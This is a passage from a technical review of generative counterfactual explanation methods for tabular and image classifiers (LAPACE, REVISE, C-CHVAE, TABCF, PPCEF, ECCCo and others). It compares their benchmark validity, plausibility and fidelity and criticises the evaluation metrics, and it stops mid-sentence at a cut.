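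Duell and colleagues evaluated LAPACE on four tabular and two image data sets, using 100 records from each and five random seeds. They compared it with three methods that optimise each counterfactual separately and account for uncertainty about the model. To measure robustness to model changes, they trained five new networks on the same data and calculated the share that assigned each counterfactual to the desired class.

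| Data set | Best baseline | AVCG-B | AVCG-R, $\epsilon = 0$ | AVCG-R, $\epsilon = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.951 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Heart Disease | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Spambase | 0.773 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.326 | 0.891 | 0.482 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.254 | 0.774 | 0.324 | 0.513 |

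LAPACE reached a validity of 1.000 for the original classifier on every tabular data set and took about a millisecond to generate each counterfactual. A standard CVAE conditioned on the desired label reached a validity of 0.22 to 0.41 on the same data, so the classifier term in the objective matters.

On the tabular data, the strictest set of masks did as well as the widest range, so these results do not show that training against many classifiers helped. The image results are better evidence that it did. With $\epsilon = 0$, the set for each image data set seems to have contained a single mask, because the baselines' scores on it have exactly the standard deviation expected of yes-or-no outcomes (0.418 for a mean of 0.774, for example). On CIFAR-10, training against essentially one classifier gave a score of 0.324, and continually drawing new masks raised it to 0.774.

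The image results also show a weakness in the theory. Duell and colleagues prove that a new classifier drawn from the distribution used in training will probably assign the counterfactual to the desired class. In their example, the desired class has an average probability of 0.95 with a variance of 0.002, so by Chebyshev's inequality there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the new classifier's probability exceeds 0.5. But on CIFAR-10, AVCG-B's counterfactuals were valid for every mask in the test set and for only 77 per cent of newly trained networks. Networks trained from scratch evidently differ from one another more than masks of the same network do, so the guarantee's premise fails for them.

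On Adult, AVCG-B's generator had probably learned to give everyone nearly the same high-income record. Its sensitivity to small input changes was 0.0000, and different codes for the same person produced almost identical results, with a diversity of 0.030 compared with 1.135 on Breast Cancer. The average distance from a counterfactual to the members of the desired class also hardly varied between people (a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 2 or more for the baselines). LAPACE-Last gives everyone nearly the same high-income records by design, and returns five of them.

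The measures in *AVCG* would not penalise this. Duell and colleagues don't report the distance between original and counterfactual, although their objective includes one. Their plausibility score is the average distance to all members of the desired class, which is smallest for a record in the middle of that class. Their sensitivity score divides the change in the counterfactual by its squared distance from the original, so a generator that moves every record further gets a better score. Even so, AVCG was more sensitive to input changes than QUCE, one of the baselines, on the other three tabular data sets.

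An earlier method with the same first author, presented in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026), includes a model of the data. It optimises each counterfactual separately, rewarding a high probability under a variational autoencoder and penalising both a low average probability of the desired class and disagreement among the sampled classifiers. On MNIST with dropout, its IM1 score was 0.93, whereas AVCG's scores were between 1.22 and 1.37 (lower is better). These scores come from separate experiments, but the difference is what one would expect if AVCG's objective lacks guidance from the data.

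Duell and Fan also bound the damage from an update. If the desired class has probability $p_1$ before the update and $p_2$ after it, then

$$p_2 \ge p_1 - 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}},$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the divergence of the new distribution over weights from the old one. A counterfactual that starts at 0.95 stays above 0.5 as long as the divergence is below about 0.101. (The factor of 2 is not needed for quantities between 0 and 1, and without it the limit rises to 0.405.)

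In their main test, Duell and Fan added 1 per cent of the training data at a time and adjusted only the network's last layer, with a very small learning rate. The divergences were below 0.0005, and the bound guaranteed probabilities of about 0.97. They note that the bound is useful only for small updates like these. Once the divergence exceeds about 0.45, the guaranteed probability for a counterfactual that starts at 0.95 falls below zero. A bank that retrains its network from scratch could easily exceed that divergence, which would leave the applicant with no useful guarantee.

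## Head-to-head comparisons with other methods

The LAPACE experiments did not include another conditional autoencoder as a baseline. Such gaps are common because researchers usually choose the data, classifier and baselines used to test their own methods. A shared benchmark should reduce that freedom. CARLA (Counterfactual And Recourse Library) is a Python library that runs many methods on the same data and classifiers and scores them in the same way. In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) used the library to compare 11 methods. C-CHVAE was not among them, although Martin Pawelczyk also led the work on that method. The most similar method in the comparison is REVISE, which follows the classifier's gradient through an autoencoder's latent space.

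### REVISE in the CARLA benchmark

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with three small hidden layers on each of the Adult, Give Me Some Credit and COMPAS data sets. Several methods cannot handle a feature with many categories, so the researchers reduced each categorical feature to two values, the most frequent one and everything else. For instance, marital roles became "husband" and "not husband".

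Their neighbour score, like the one in the DEAR experiments, is the share of a counterfactual's nearest real records (here five) that the classifier puts in the desired class. A second measure counts changes to features the user declared fixed (age, sex and race on Adult, and age on Give Me Some Credit). A third counts redundant changes, which one could undo without losing the desired decision.

The table gives the results for the neural network. CLUE searches an autoencoder's latent space for inputs the classifier is confident about. FACE returns real records, and the version used here links records within a set distance of each other.

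| Data set | Method | Validity | Neighbour score | Fixed features changed | Redundant changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | REVISE | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 8.65 | 8.33 |
| Adult | CLUE | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 8.05 | 2.70 |
| Adult | FACE | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.45 | 5.19 | 4.36 |
| Adult | DiCE | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Adult | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.77 | 0.01 |
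| Give Me Some Credit | REVISE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 9.50 | 4.56 |
| Give Me Some Credit | CLUE | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 9.39 | 1.91 |
| Give Me Some Credit | FACE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 8.06 | 19.44 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 6.64 | 0.01 |

REVISE always changed the decision, but its neighbour scores are less informative than they look. In Give Me Some Credit, 93 per cent of borrowers have the desired outcome, so a record picked at random would score about 0.9. In Adult, only 24 per cent of people have high incomes, and REVISE's 0.20 is roughly what a random record would get. DiCE, which has no model of the data in this benchmark, scored 0.71. REVISE's score on Adult rose to 0.62 with logistic regression, so the score depends heavily on the classifier.

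REVISE made the smallest total changes of the five methods that account for the data distribution, in three of the four combinations of data set and classifier in the main results. It also changed the most features, along with CLUE. Pawelczyk and colleagues think the likely cause is imprecise reconstruction by the decoder, which fits the signs of reconstruction error in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Imprecise reconstruction would also explain the redundant changes. The redundancy check reverts one feature at a time while the others stay changed, so a count of 9.5 does not mean that all of these changes could be undone together.

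REVISE has no mechanism for keeping immutable features fixed, and it changed the borrower's age 97 per cent of the time on Give Me Some Credit. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe their running times as a rough estimate. They say the autoencoder methods were the fastest in their group because the training time is spread over many explanations, but REVISE took almost twice as long as FACE on Adult.

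### The version of C-CHVAE in CARLA

CARLA's current documentation lists C-CHVAE and CRUDS among the available methods, so the developers must have added both after the benchmark. Later papers take their C-CHVAE scores from CARLA's code, which appears to contain a simpler model than the published one.

The evidence is a set of C-CHVAE settings from a CARLA tutorial, which a GitHub user, aredelmeier (2022), quoted in *Small errors with new REViSE, CCHVAE, and CRUD code* while proposing a correction. A developer replied that this version of the tutorial was outdated and deleted it, so the settings are only indirect evidence about the current code. They specify an autoencoder with layers of 512, 256 and 8 units after the input layer, trained for five epochs. They don't include the column types (amount, count or category) or the number of mixture components, both of which the original C-CHVAE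 requires. It uses the column types to give each type its own distribution.

The proposed correction sets the width of the input layer to the number of features that may change, as does a developer's example for REVISE in the same discussion. This leaves no room for the immutable features. If the code feeds nothing else to the encoder, the autoencoder is not conditional. The search would still keep age and sex fixed by copying them back, but age would no longer influence even the starting point in the latent space.

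A second library has much the same design. Its documentation page, *CCHVAE*, lists almost identical settings plus a weight for the KL term, but again no setting for feature types. It also expands the name as "Conditional Counterfactual Hierarchical VAE", although the H originally stood for "heterogeneous", the property of the data that the separate distributions were meant to handle. So a C-CHVAE score from either library probably measures C-CHVAE's search on top of an ordinary variational autoencoder.

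### TABCF: a transformer for mixed features

Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) compared their method, TABCF, with baselines that all used CARLA's code. Like REVISE, TABCF searches a latent space by gradient descent, but it uses a different autoencoder. It is designed to correct what they call feature-type bias, a tendency to change numerical features and leave categorical ones alone.

They trace this bias to rounding. If a record stores a person's occupation as 1 for "clerk" and 0 for "manager", one gradient step might move these values to 0.9 and 0.1. The earlier methods round after every step, which restores 1 and 0, so small steps towards "manager" never add up. Small changes to a numerical feature such as income do add up.

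TABCF first turns every feature into a vector of the same length. A number multiplies a learned vector, and a category selects a row from a learned table. A transformer, a network in which each of these vectors can draw on all the others, then compresses the record into a latent code. To decode a categorical feature, TABCF computes

$$\frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

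for each category $i$, where $p_i$ is the decoder's probability for that category, $g_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ controls how sharp the result is. The largest value determines the category. With this kind of noise, a category with probability 0.3 wins 30 per cent of the time. The classifier receives a proper record with exactly one occupation, but the gradient passes through the unrounded values. The search never rounds the latent code itself, so small steps towards another occupation can accumulate.

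The experiments used five data sets with 1,000 test records each, and validity is a share of all 1,000 records. "Numerical change" is the sum of absolute changes in the numerical features, measured in standard deviations. "Categories changed" is the share of categorical features that differ from the original. Both of these measures are averaged over valid counterfactuals only.

| Data set | Validity: REVISE | C-CHVAE | TABCF | Numerical change: REVISE | C-CHVAE | TABCF | Categories changed: REVISE | C-CHVAE | TABCF |
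|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.13 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 7.56 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Credit Default | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Adult | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

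Panagiotou and colleagues conclude that TABCF outperforms the existing methods, but its advantage over C-CHVAE is narrow. TABCF produced valid counterfactuals slightly more often on four data sets and less often on Adult. C-CHVAE made the smallest numerical changes on all five data sets and never changed more categories than TABCF. TABCF's clear advantage was in leaving some numerical features unchanged. C-CHVAE changed every numerical feature almost every time, while TABCF changed 54 per cent of them on Adult and between 86 and 99 per cent on the other data sets.

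That last measure counts any difference, however small. An income reproduced to within a dollar still counts as changed, so C-CHVAE's score may reflect imprecise reconstruction more than a preference for changing numerical features. The methods do show some real difference in balance, though. Adult has four numerical and eight categorical features in this experiment, so C-CHVAE changed about four numbers and two categories per person, while TABCF changed about two numbers and three categories.

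The paper's survey of related work mistakenly places C-CHVAE among the methods that use gradient descent and need a differentiable classifier. A later section correctly describes it as searching by random sampling. The difference matters when reading the table, because C-CHVAE reached an average validity of 0.97 with only query access to the classifier, while REVISE reached 0.54 with access to the gradient. C-CHVAE keeps widening its search until it finds a valid counterfactual, but gradient descent can get stuck, particularly if rounding interrupts it.

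Training may also have been unequal. Panagiotou and colleagues trained TABCF's autoencoder for 4,000 epochs. If they trained the baselines for only the five epochs in CARLA's example settings, C-CHVAE might have done even better with more training.

The comparison does not measure plausibility, although realism is the main reason for training an autoencoder. TABCF could produce implausible counterfactuals. The weight on its KL term falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 during training to favour accurate reconstruction, so little keeps the codes of different people in one connected region. A penalty on distance in the latent space keeps the search near the applicant's code, but it may still cross gaps between real cases. TABCF also has no condition and cannot hold age or sex fixed. Panagiotou and colleagues suggest conditioning the latent space as future work.

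### Normalising flows

A variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on how probable a record is. A normalising flow gives the exact value under its model, because it transforms records into codes by steps that one can reverse without loss. If $g$ turns a record into a code, then

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p\big(g(x)\big) + \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term accounts for how much $g$ stretches or shrinks distances. Suppose incomes, in thousands of pounds, average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and $g$ subtracts 40 and divides by 5. An income of 45 becomes the code 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Because $g$ shrinks distances by a factor of 5, the density of the income itself is 0.242/5, or 0.048. Real flows chain many such steps, and neural networks compute the shifts and scales.

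In 2024 Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, built this density into the search. Their method, PPCEF, edits the record directly by gradient descent and minimises

$$d(x,x') + \lambda\Big[\max\big(0.5+\varepsilon-p(y'|x'),\,0\big) + \max\big(\delta-p(x'|y'),\,0\big)\Big].$$

The first penalty falls to zero once the classifier favours the desired class by a small margin $\varepsilon$. The second falls to zero once the density of the counterfactual among members of that class reaches $\delta$, the median density of the training data. Once both are zero, only the distance term remains, so PPCEF does not push a counterfactual further into the class than the threshold requires.

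The threshold is strict, since about half of the training records fall below their own median. The table shows results on HELOC with logistic regression. CBCE builds counterfactuals from the values of real records, and CEGP is the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise.

| Method | Share above density threshold | LOF | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBCE | 0.54 | 1.10 | 2.84 |
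| CEGP | 0.29 | 35 million | 0.26 |
| Wachter | 0.00 | 265 million | 0.74 |
| PPCEF | 1.00 | 65 million | 0.90 |

PPCEF's perfect score is partly circular, because the flow used to score the counterfactuals also guided their generation. The local outlier factor (LOF), which does not use the flow, points to the opposite conclusion. However, LOF values in the millions probably come from duplicate records in the data. The distance between duplicates is zero, so their density is practically infinite, and any counterfactual beside them looks like an extreme outlier. A few such cases would dominate the average. With another classifier on HELOC, a differentiable ensemble of decision trees, PPCEF's LOF was a normal 1.08. Neither metric is therefore a reliable guide to plausibility on this data set.

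PPCEF processes many records at once and took 12 seconds for the whole HELOC test set, compared with 1,600 seconds for Wachter and colleagues' method. It requires gradient access. Wielopolski and colleagues tested it only on numerical data and did not compare it with a conditional autoencoder.

Sumiya and Shouno (2024) directly compare a flow with a conditional autoencoder in *Model-Based Counterfactual Explanations Incorporating Feature Space Attributes for Tabular Data*. Their method, FastDCFlow, encodes the applicant with a flow, adds random noise to the code and reverses the flow, so it produces many counterfactuals without a new search. Training combines the likelihood of the data with penalties for a low predicted score and for distance, so it needs the classifier's gradient. One baseline was a conditional version of the Mahajan generator. In the table, similarity compares the average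 counterfactuals of different people, and a value of 1 means that they all lie in the same direction from the average record.

| Data set | Similarity between people: CVAE | Flow | Distance: CVAE | Flow | Share with a higher score: CVAE | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Bank Marketing | 1.00 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Churn (telecom customers) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

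The conditional autoencoder evidently produced much the same recommendations for everyone, as AVCG-B seems to have done on the Adult dataset. Sumiya and Shouno attribute this to the KL term, which can outweigh the need to encode differences between people. The flow model's recommendations varied with the individual and stayed closer to the original input.

However, the flow's counterfactuals may be closer to the originals partly because many stop short of changing the decision. Sumiya and Shouno count a counterfactual as valid if its predicted score is higher than the original's, even if the decision stays the same. The flow's average predicted probability was 0.51 on Adult and 0.45 on Churn, so many of its "valid" counterfactuals would still fall below the usual decision threshold of 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of autoencoder can collapse to a single answer, but not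 that the flow finds closer counterfactuals that change the decision.

### Adversarial random forests

Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, replace the neural network with trees, which often suit tables better. An adversarial random forest starts with crude synthetic data and trains a forest to tell them from real records. The forest's leaves divide the records into small groups. The method draws new synthetic records by sampling each feature separately within a leaf, trains another forest to detect those, and repeats until the forest can no longer tell the difference. By then the features should be nearly independent within each leaf, which gives the density

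$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{l} \pi_l \prod_j \hat p_{l,j}(x_j),$$

where the sum runs over the leaves that contain $x$, $\pi_l$ is the weight of leaf $l$ and $\hat p_{l,j}$ is the distribution of feature $j$ in it.

Dandl and colleagues generate counterfactuals by adding the classifier's prediction to the data as a column, then sampling records with the desired prediction. They can also fix other features. If an applicant is 50, the method uses only the forest's leaves that allow an age of 50 and reweights them, so the other features suit that age. C-CHVAE's conditioning had the same purpose, but its released decoder never receives the age. Because the forest may have learned the classifier imperfectly, the method runs the samples through the classifier and keeps those with the desired decision. The method needs only query access to the classifier, and it handles categories without turning them into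 numbers.

Dandl and colleagues generated their test data from known distributions, so they could calculate how probable each counterfactual really was. Almost no other plausibility score has this advantage. They explained an XGBoost classifier's predictions for ten records per data set. Their forest-based counterfactuals were on average more plausible than those from MOC (an evolutionary search) and NICE (which copies values from a real neighbour), but tended to be somewhat further from the original and to change more features.

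The same experiment also tested the plausibility measures. The forest's density had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true plausibility, against 0.69 for MOC's default measure, the distance to the nearest real record. That distance doesn't show whether the nearest record is isolated or has many others around it. The result is useful for the whole field, though it comes from artificial data with at most 20 features.

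Dandl and colleagues argue that autoencoders are less suitable for tabular data, but their experiments include no counterfactuals generated by one. NICE uses an autoencoder, but only to score candidates. Their example on real data also shows that a good density estimate does not prevent infeasible advice. For a batch of poor Taiwanese coffee from 2014, one counterfactual moved production to Colombia, doubled the altitude and switched to the most common variety there. That combination is realistic, but the counterfactual also moved the harvest back to 2013, which is impossible.

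### Probabilistic circuits: LiCE and PAR

A probabilistic circuit calculates an exact probability from sums and products. Suppose 60 per cent of approved applicants are employees and 40 per cent are self-employed. Among employees, half have a middle income and 20 per cent have low debt. Among the self-employed, the figures are 10 and 70 per cent. If income and debt are independent within each group, the probability of a middle income with low debt is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.088$. A real circuit nests many such steps. An autoencoder would have to integrate over all latent codes to calculate the same probability. The circuit's result is exact only under its own model, which can still be wrong about real applicants.

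LiCE (Nemecek et al., 2025) combines such a circuit with mixed-integer optimisation. It translates the classifier and the circuit into linear constraints, then searches for a close counterfactual with a high likelihood. Translating a neural network requires access to its weights, not just its gradients. In *PAR*, Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) argue that the translation creates many binary variables, which make LiCE slow on larger problems.

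PAR, the paper's own method, trains a generator once, then produces each counterfactual with a forward pass and a local search. Training rewards counterfactuals that are probable under a circuit modelling approved applicants and improbable under one modelling refused applicants. Further penalties cover the classifier's decision, the expected number of changes and uncertainty between categories. PAR divides numerical features into ranges, so it would recommend an income range instead of an exact figure. It strictly enforces rules such as "age must not fall" by removing the forbidden categories before it chooses.

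The generator receives the immutable features, the applicant's likelihood under the circuit for approved people, and a summary of the distances to nearby approved records and their likelihoods. It is penalized for changing the applicant's current income or debt, but it does not receive those values directly. The local search presumably compensates for some of this missing information.

Sabu and colleagues correctly object that C-CHVAE has no exact likelihood and checks for outliers only after generating a counterfactual. They report that their method, PAR, performs better overall than existing methods on validity, similarity to the original, sparsity and plausibility. But PAR needs a differentiable classifier for training, so it can't replace C-CHVAE when only query access to the classifier is available.

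### Why the scores do not add up across papers

These results cannot be combined into one ranking, and the validity figures for REVISE and C-CHVAE show why. Where there are two figures, the first is for logistic regression and the second for a neural network.

| Method | Data set | CARLA benchmark | DEAR experiments | TABCF experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Adult | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.84 |
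| REVISE | Give Me Some Credit | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.13 |
| C-CHVAE | Adult | – | 0.54 / 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C-CHVAE | Give Me Some Credit | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 |

REVISE found a counterfactual for every refused borrower in one study, but for about one in eight in another that used the same library. Its neighbour scores on the Adult dataset also varied. In the CARLA benchmark, it scored higher with logistic regression (0.62) than with a neural network (0.20), but in the DEAR experiments it scored higher with a neural network (0.72) than with logistic regression (0.37).

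Preprocessing probably accounts for some of this. The CARLA benchmark allowed two values per category, while TABCF's data kept all of them, so rounding has more chances to block a gradient search. Wielopolski and colleagues discarded records until the classes were equal in size, which changes the classifier's decision boundary and therefore which people need a counterfactual.

Distances also depend on how researchers scale the features. Suppose incomes range from 0 to £200,000 with a standard deviation of £20,000. A £10,000 rise counts as a distance of 0.05 if researchers scale each feature to run from 0 to 1, as Wielopolski and colleagues did, and as 0.5 if they divide by the standard deviation, as in TABCF's scores. Some papers then add up the distances for each feature, and others average them.

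Plausibility is harder still to compare, because the measures have different meanings. CARLA's neighbour score ignores how far away the neighbours are, PPCEF's score comes from a normalizing flow, and Dandl and colleagues used the true density, which is unknown for real borrowers.

Averaging over valid counterfactuals only can reverse a ranking within one table. In a hypothetical group of 100 refused applicants, 50 are close to approval. One method finds a counterfactual for everyone, with a change of 1 for the close cases and 5 for the others, averaging 3. A second method succeeds only for the close cases, with a change of 1.5 for each. Its average is half as large, although it did worse for every applicant. In TABCF's results for Give Me Some Credit, REVISE's averages cover about 130 people and C-CHVAE's about 960. Comparing the methods only on people for whom both succeeded would remove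 this distortion, as long as the table also shows validity for the full group.

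## Whether a plausible counterfactual still explains the classifier

Realism has counted in a counterfactual's favour in the comparisons so far. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) objects that realism can hide a fault in the classifier. When a separate generative model makes a counterfactual realistic, the counterfactual mostly shows what the generative model has learned about the data, and the classifier only has to give it the desired label.

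Suppose a bank's classifier approves anyone who earns more than £45,000 or, through a quirk of training, has a recorded debt below zero. No real applicant has a negative debt, so a search through an autoencoder's latent space would keep returning counterfactuals with a higher income. These would be sound advice for applicants, but they wouldn't reveal that the classifier also approves negative debts.

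Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a simple network that classifies more than 90 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. They used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Schut, which greedily changes the most influential pixels until the classifier is confident, produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space, produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so its output cannot show which of them best represents what it has learned.

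### The distribution implied by a classifier

A counterfactual $x'$ is plausible, in their definition, if it could be a draw from $p(x|y')$, the true distribution of the desired class $y'$. It is faithful if it could be a draw from $p_\theta(x|y')$, the distribution implied by the classifier's own weights $\theta$. (They reserve "fidelity" for mere agreement with the classifier's predictions, which every valid counterfactual has.)

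The implied distribution comes from the classifier's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. The energy $E_\theta(x|y')$ is the logit of the desired class with its sign reversed, and $p_\theta(x|y')$ is proportional to $e^{-E_\theta(x|y')}$. To sample from it, one starts at a random input and repeats

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x|y') + \epsilon\, r,$$

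where $r$ is standard normal noise. Each step moves the input towards a higher score and then shakes it a little. With $n$ such samples $\hat x_i$, the measure of infidelity is the average distance

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x'-\hat x_i\|.$$

Replacing the samples with real records of the desired class gives the corresponding measure of implausibility. Lower is better for both.

Two classifiers could give every possible applicant the same probabilities and still have different implied distributions, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 0 and 2 give the same probabilities (0.12 and 0.88) as logits of 5 and 7. Adding an amount that varies from input to input to both logits changes the energies, and therefore the samples, but not the predictions.

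Altmeyer and colleagues also sample with noise of 0.01, although the formula requires about 1.4 for their step size. Their samples therefore probably gather where the logit is highest instead of representing the whole distribution. On real data, they draw only ten samples for each counterfactual.

### ECCCo: a search without an autoencoder

Their own method, ECCCo, edits the record directly by gradient descent and minimises

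$$\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big) + \lambda_1\, d(x,x') + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x'|y') + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are a general form of Wachter and colleagues' objective. The third pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier scores highly for the desired class. The samples used for evaluation also tend to lie there, so the infidelity measure favours ECCCo by design.

The last term penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which calibrates a classifier on held-out records. For each record, the method calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, then picks a threshold that most of these values stay below. The prediction set of a new input contains every class for which 1 minus the predicted probability is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give values of 0.4 and 0.6, so both classes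 are in the set. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give values of 0.1 and 0.9, so only the first class is. $\Omega$ is a smooth penalty on the size of this set.

A variant, ECCCo+, changes the input only along the data's top principal components, the linear directions in which the data varies most. It uses as many components as REVISE's autoencoder has latent dimensions.

### ECCCo against REVISE

Altmeyer and colleagues tested these methods on several kinds of classifier. The table covers ensembles of five ordinary neural networks and ensembles of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. The averages include counterfactuals that did not change the classifier's decision.

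| Data set | Ensemble | Distance to classifier's samples: ECCCo | ECCCo+ | REVISE | Wachter | Distance to real records: ECCCo | ECCCo+ | REVISE | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | ordinary | 3.71 | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.06 | 1.98 | 1.25 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| California Housing | joint energy | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| Give Me Some Credit | ordinary | 3.86 | 3.81 | 4.08 | 4.11 | 2.16 | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
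| Give Me Some Credit | joint energy | 1.29 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.13 |

For the ordinary networks, the better version of ECCCo was about 7 per cent closer to the classifier's samples than REVISE. Almost all of this improvement came from the energy term. On California Housing, removing the uncertainty penalty raised ECCCo's distance only from 3.71 to 3.72, whereas removing the energy term raised it to 4.05, about the same as for Wachter and colleagues' method.

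REVISE was at least as close to the classifier's samples as Wachter and colleagues' method, which uses no generative model, in every row. These results therefore give little evidence that the autoencoder itself reduces fidelity to the classifier. On a simple synthetic problem with two separable classes, however, REVISE was farther from the classifier's samples than Wachter and colleagues' method (0.53 against 0.46 with a single ordinary network). On handwritten digits, the differences were tiny. ECCCo and REVISE scored 0.243 and 0.248 for the simple network, and both scored 0.248 for a convolutional one.

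The plausibility columns support the objection better. With the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were much further from real records than REVISE's, and on Give Me Some Credit they were more than twice as far as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. With the joint energy models, ECCCo's counterfactuals were nearly as plausible as REVISE's on California Housing. The plausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals thus depends on the classifier, while REVISE's distance from real records hardly changed between classifiers. An auditor could take ECCCo's implausible counterfactuals as a warning about the ordinary networks, but would get no such warning from REVISE.

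Only 60 to 74 per cent of REVISE's counterfactuals were valid in these experiments, compared with at least 97 per cent for both versions of ECCCo.

ECCCo and the sampling used to measure infidelity both need access to the classifier's gradients. Altmeyer and colleagues did not apply ECCCo to decision trees, though they suggest that searches without gradients could use the same penalties. Such a search would still need the classifier's logits to compute the energy term, and a service that returns only labels or probabilities does not generally provide them. ECCCo therefore cannot replace C-CHVAE or LAPACE when the classifier can only be queried.

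### How far the replies go

One reply is that a person who wants a loan needs an attainable change more than a description of the classifier. In an early draft of *ECCCos from the Black Box*, Altmeyer accepts that depending on a separate generative model is not necessarily a problem when the aim is to help the affected person, but adds that it can become a weakness. For example, with a badly trained autoencoder, REVISE failed to turn an 8 into a plausible 3.

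This reply covers only getting a better decision next time, one of the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues gave for counterfactual explanations. It does not help someone who wants to understand or contest the original decision. If a refusal depended on an absurd rule, that rule might be the best ground for an appeal, but realistic advice could leave it out.

Another reply is that anyone with query access can submit the counterfactual to the classifier and check the decision. This catches counterfactuals that the classifier does not assign to the intended class, which post-hoc VCNet often produced. It does not answer the objection, because Altmeyer and colleagues already assume that the counterfactuals are valid, and all three versions of the 7 would pass this check.

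A counterfactual that gets the desired label from the current classifier may also lose it when the classifier is retrained. In *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025) used REVISE to turn handwritten 1s into 8s, and the classifier labelled every result an 8. They then retrained the classifier ten times from different random starting weights. On average, 19.5 per cent of the counterfactuals lost the desired label, although the original classifier had an accuracy of 99.95 per cent. When they started from five other digits and used a multi-class classifier, 4.6 per cent lost it.

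Not all generative methods are this fragile. Sahatova and colleagues also tested C3LT, which learns a general mapping from the codes of one class to those of another. Retraining invalidated at most 0.5 per cent of its counterfactuals, but in the task with 1s and 8s, only 65 per cent were valid before retraining.

The third reply is that training the autoencoder on the classifier's predictions, as post-hoc VCNet and LAPACE do, ties it to the classifier. By Bayes' theorem, such an autoencoder learns an approximation of

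$$p(x\,|\,\text{approved}) \;\propto\; p(x)\; P_f(\text{approved}\,|\,x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of real records and $P_f$ is the classifier's probability of approval. Suppose the classifier favours one postcode. Approved records will then contain more people from that postcode, and the generated counterfactuals should reflect this. But where $p(x)$ is practically zero the product is too, whatever the classifier does there. The rule about negative debt would remain invisible.

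This reply therefore fails for faults outside the data, and it is not guaranteed to work even for faults that affect real applicants. In the *DISSECT* experiments, a conditional autoencoder trained on a smile classifier's predictions produced changes that did not correlate with the classifier's response.

Someone with only query access could check a plausible counterfactual by running a search that has no model of the data, such as Growing Spheres, alongside the autoencoder. If the search reverses the decision with a tiny, unrealistic change where the autoencoder proposes a large one, the classifier probably depends on something that the plausible counterfactual does not show. This check would not require logits, gradients or an implied distribution.

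### Moving plausibility into the classifier

If strange counterfactuals reflect a badly trained classifier, one remedy is to train it differently. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals during training and use them to correct the classifier. For a sample of training records, the program picks a different class $y'$ and runs a gradient search against the current classifier. It then updates the classifier's weights to minimise

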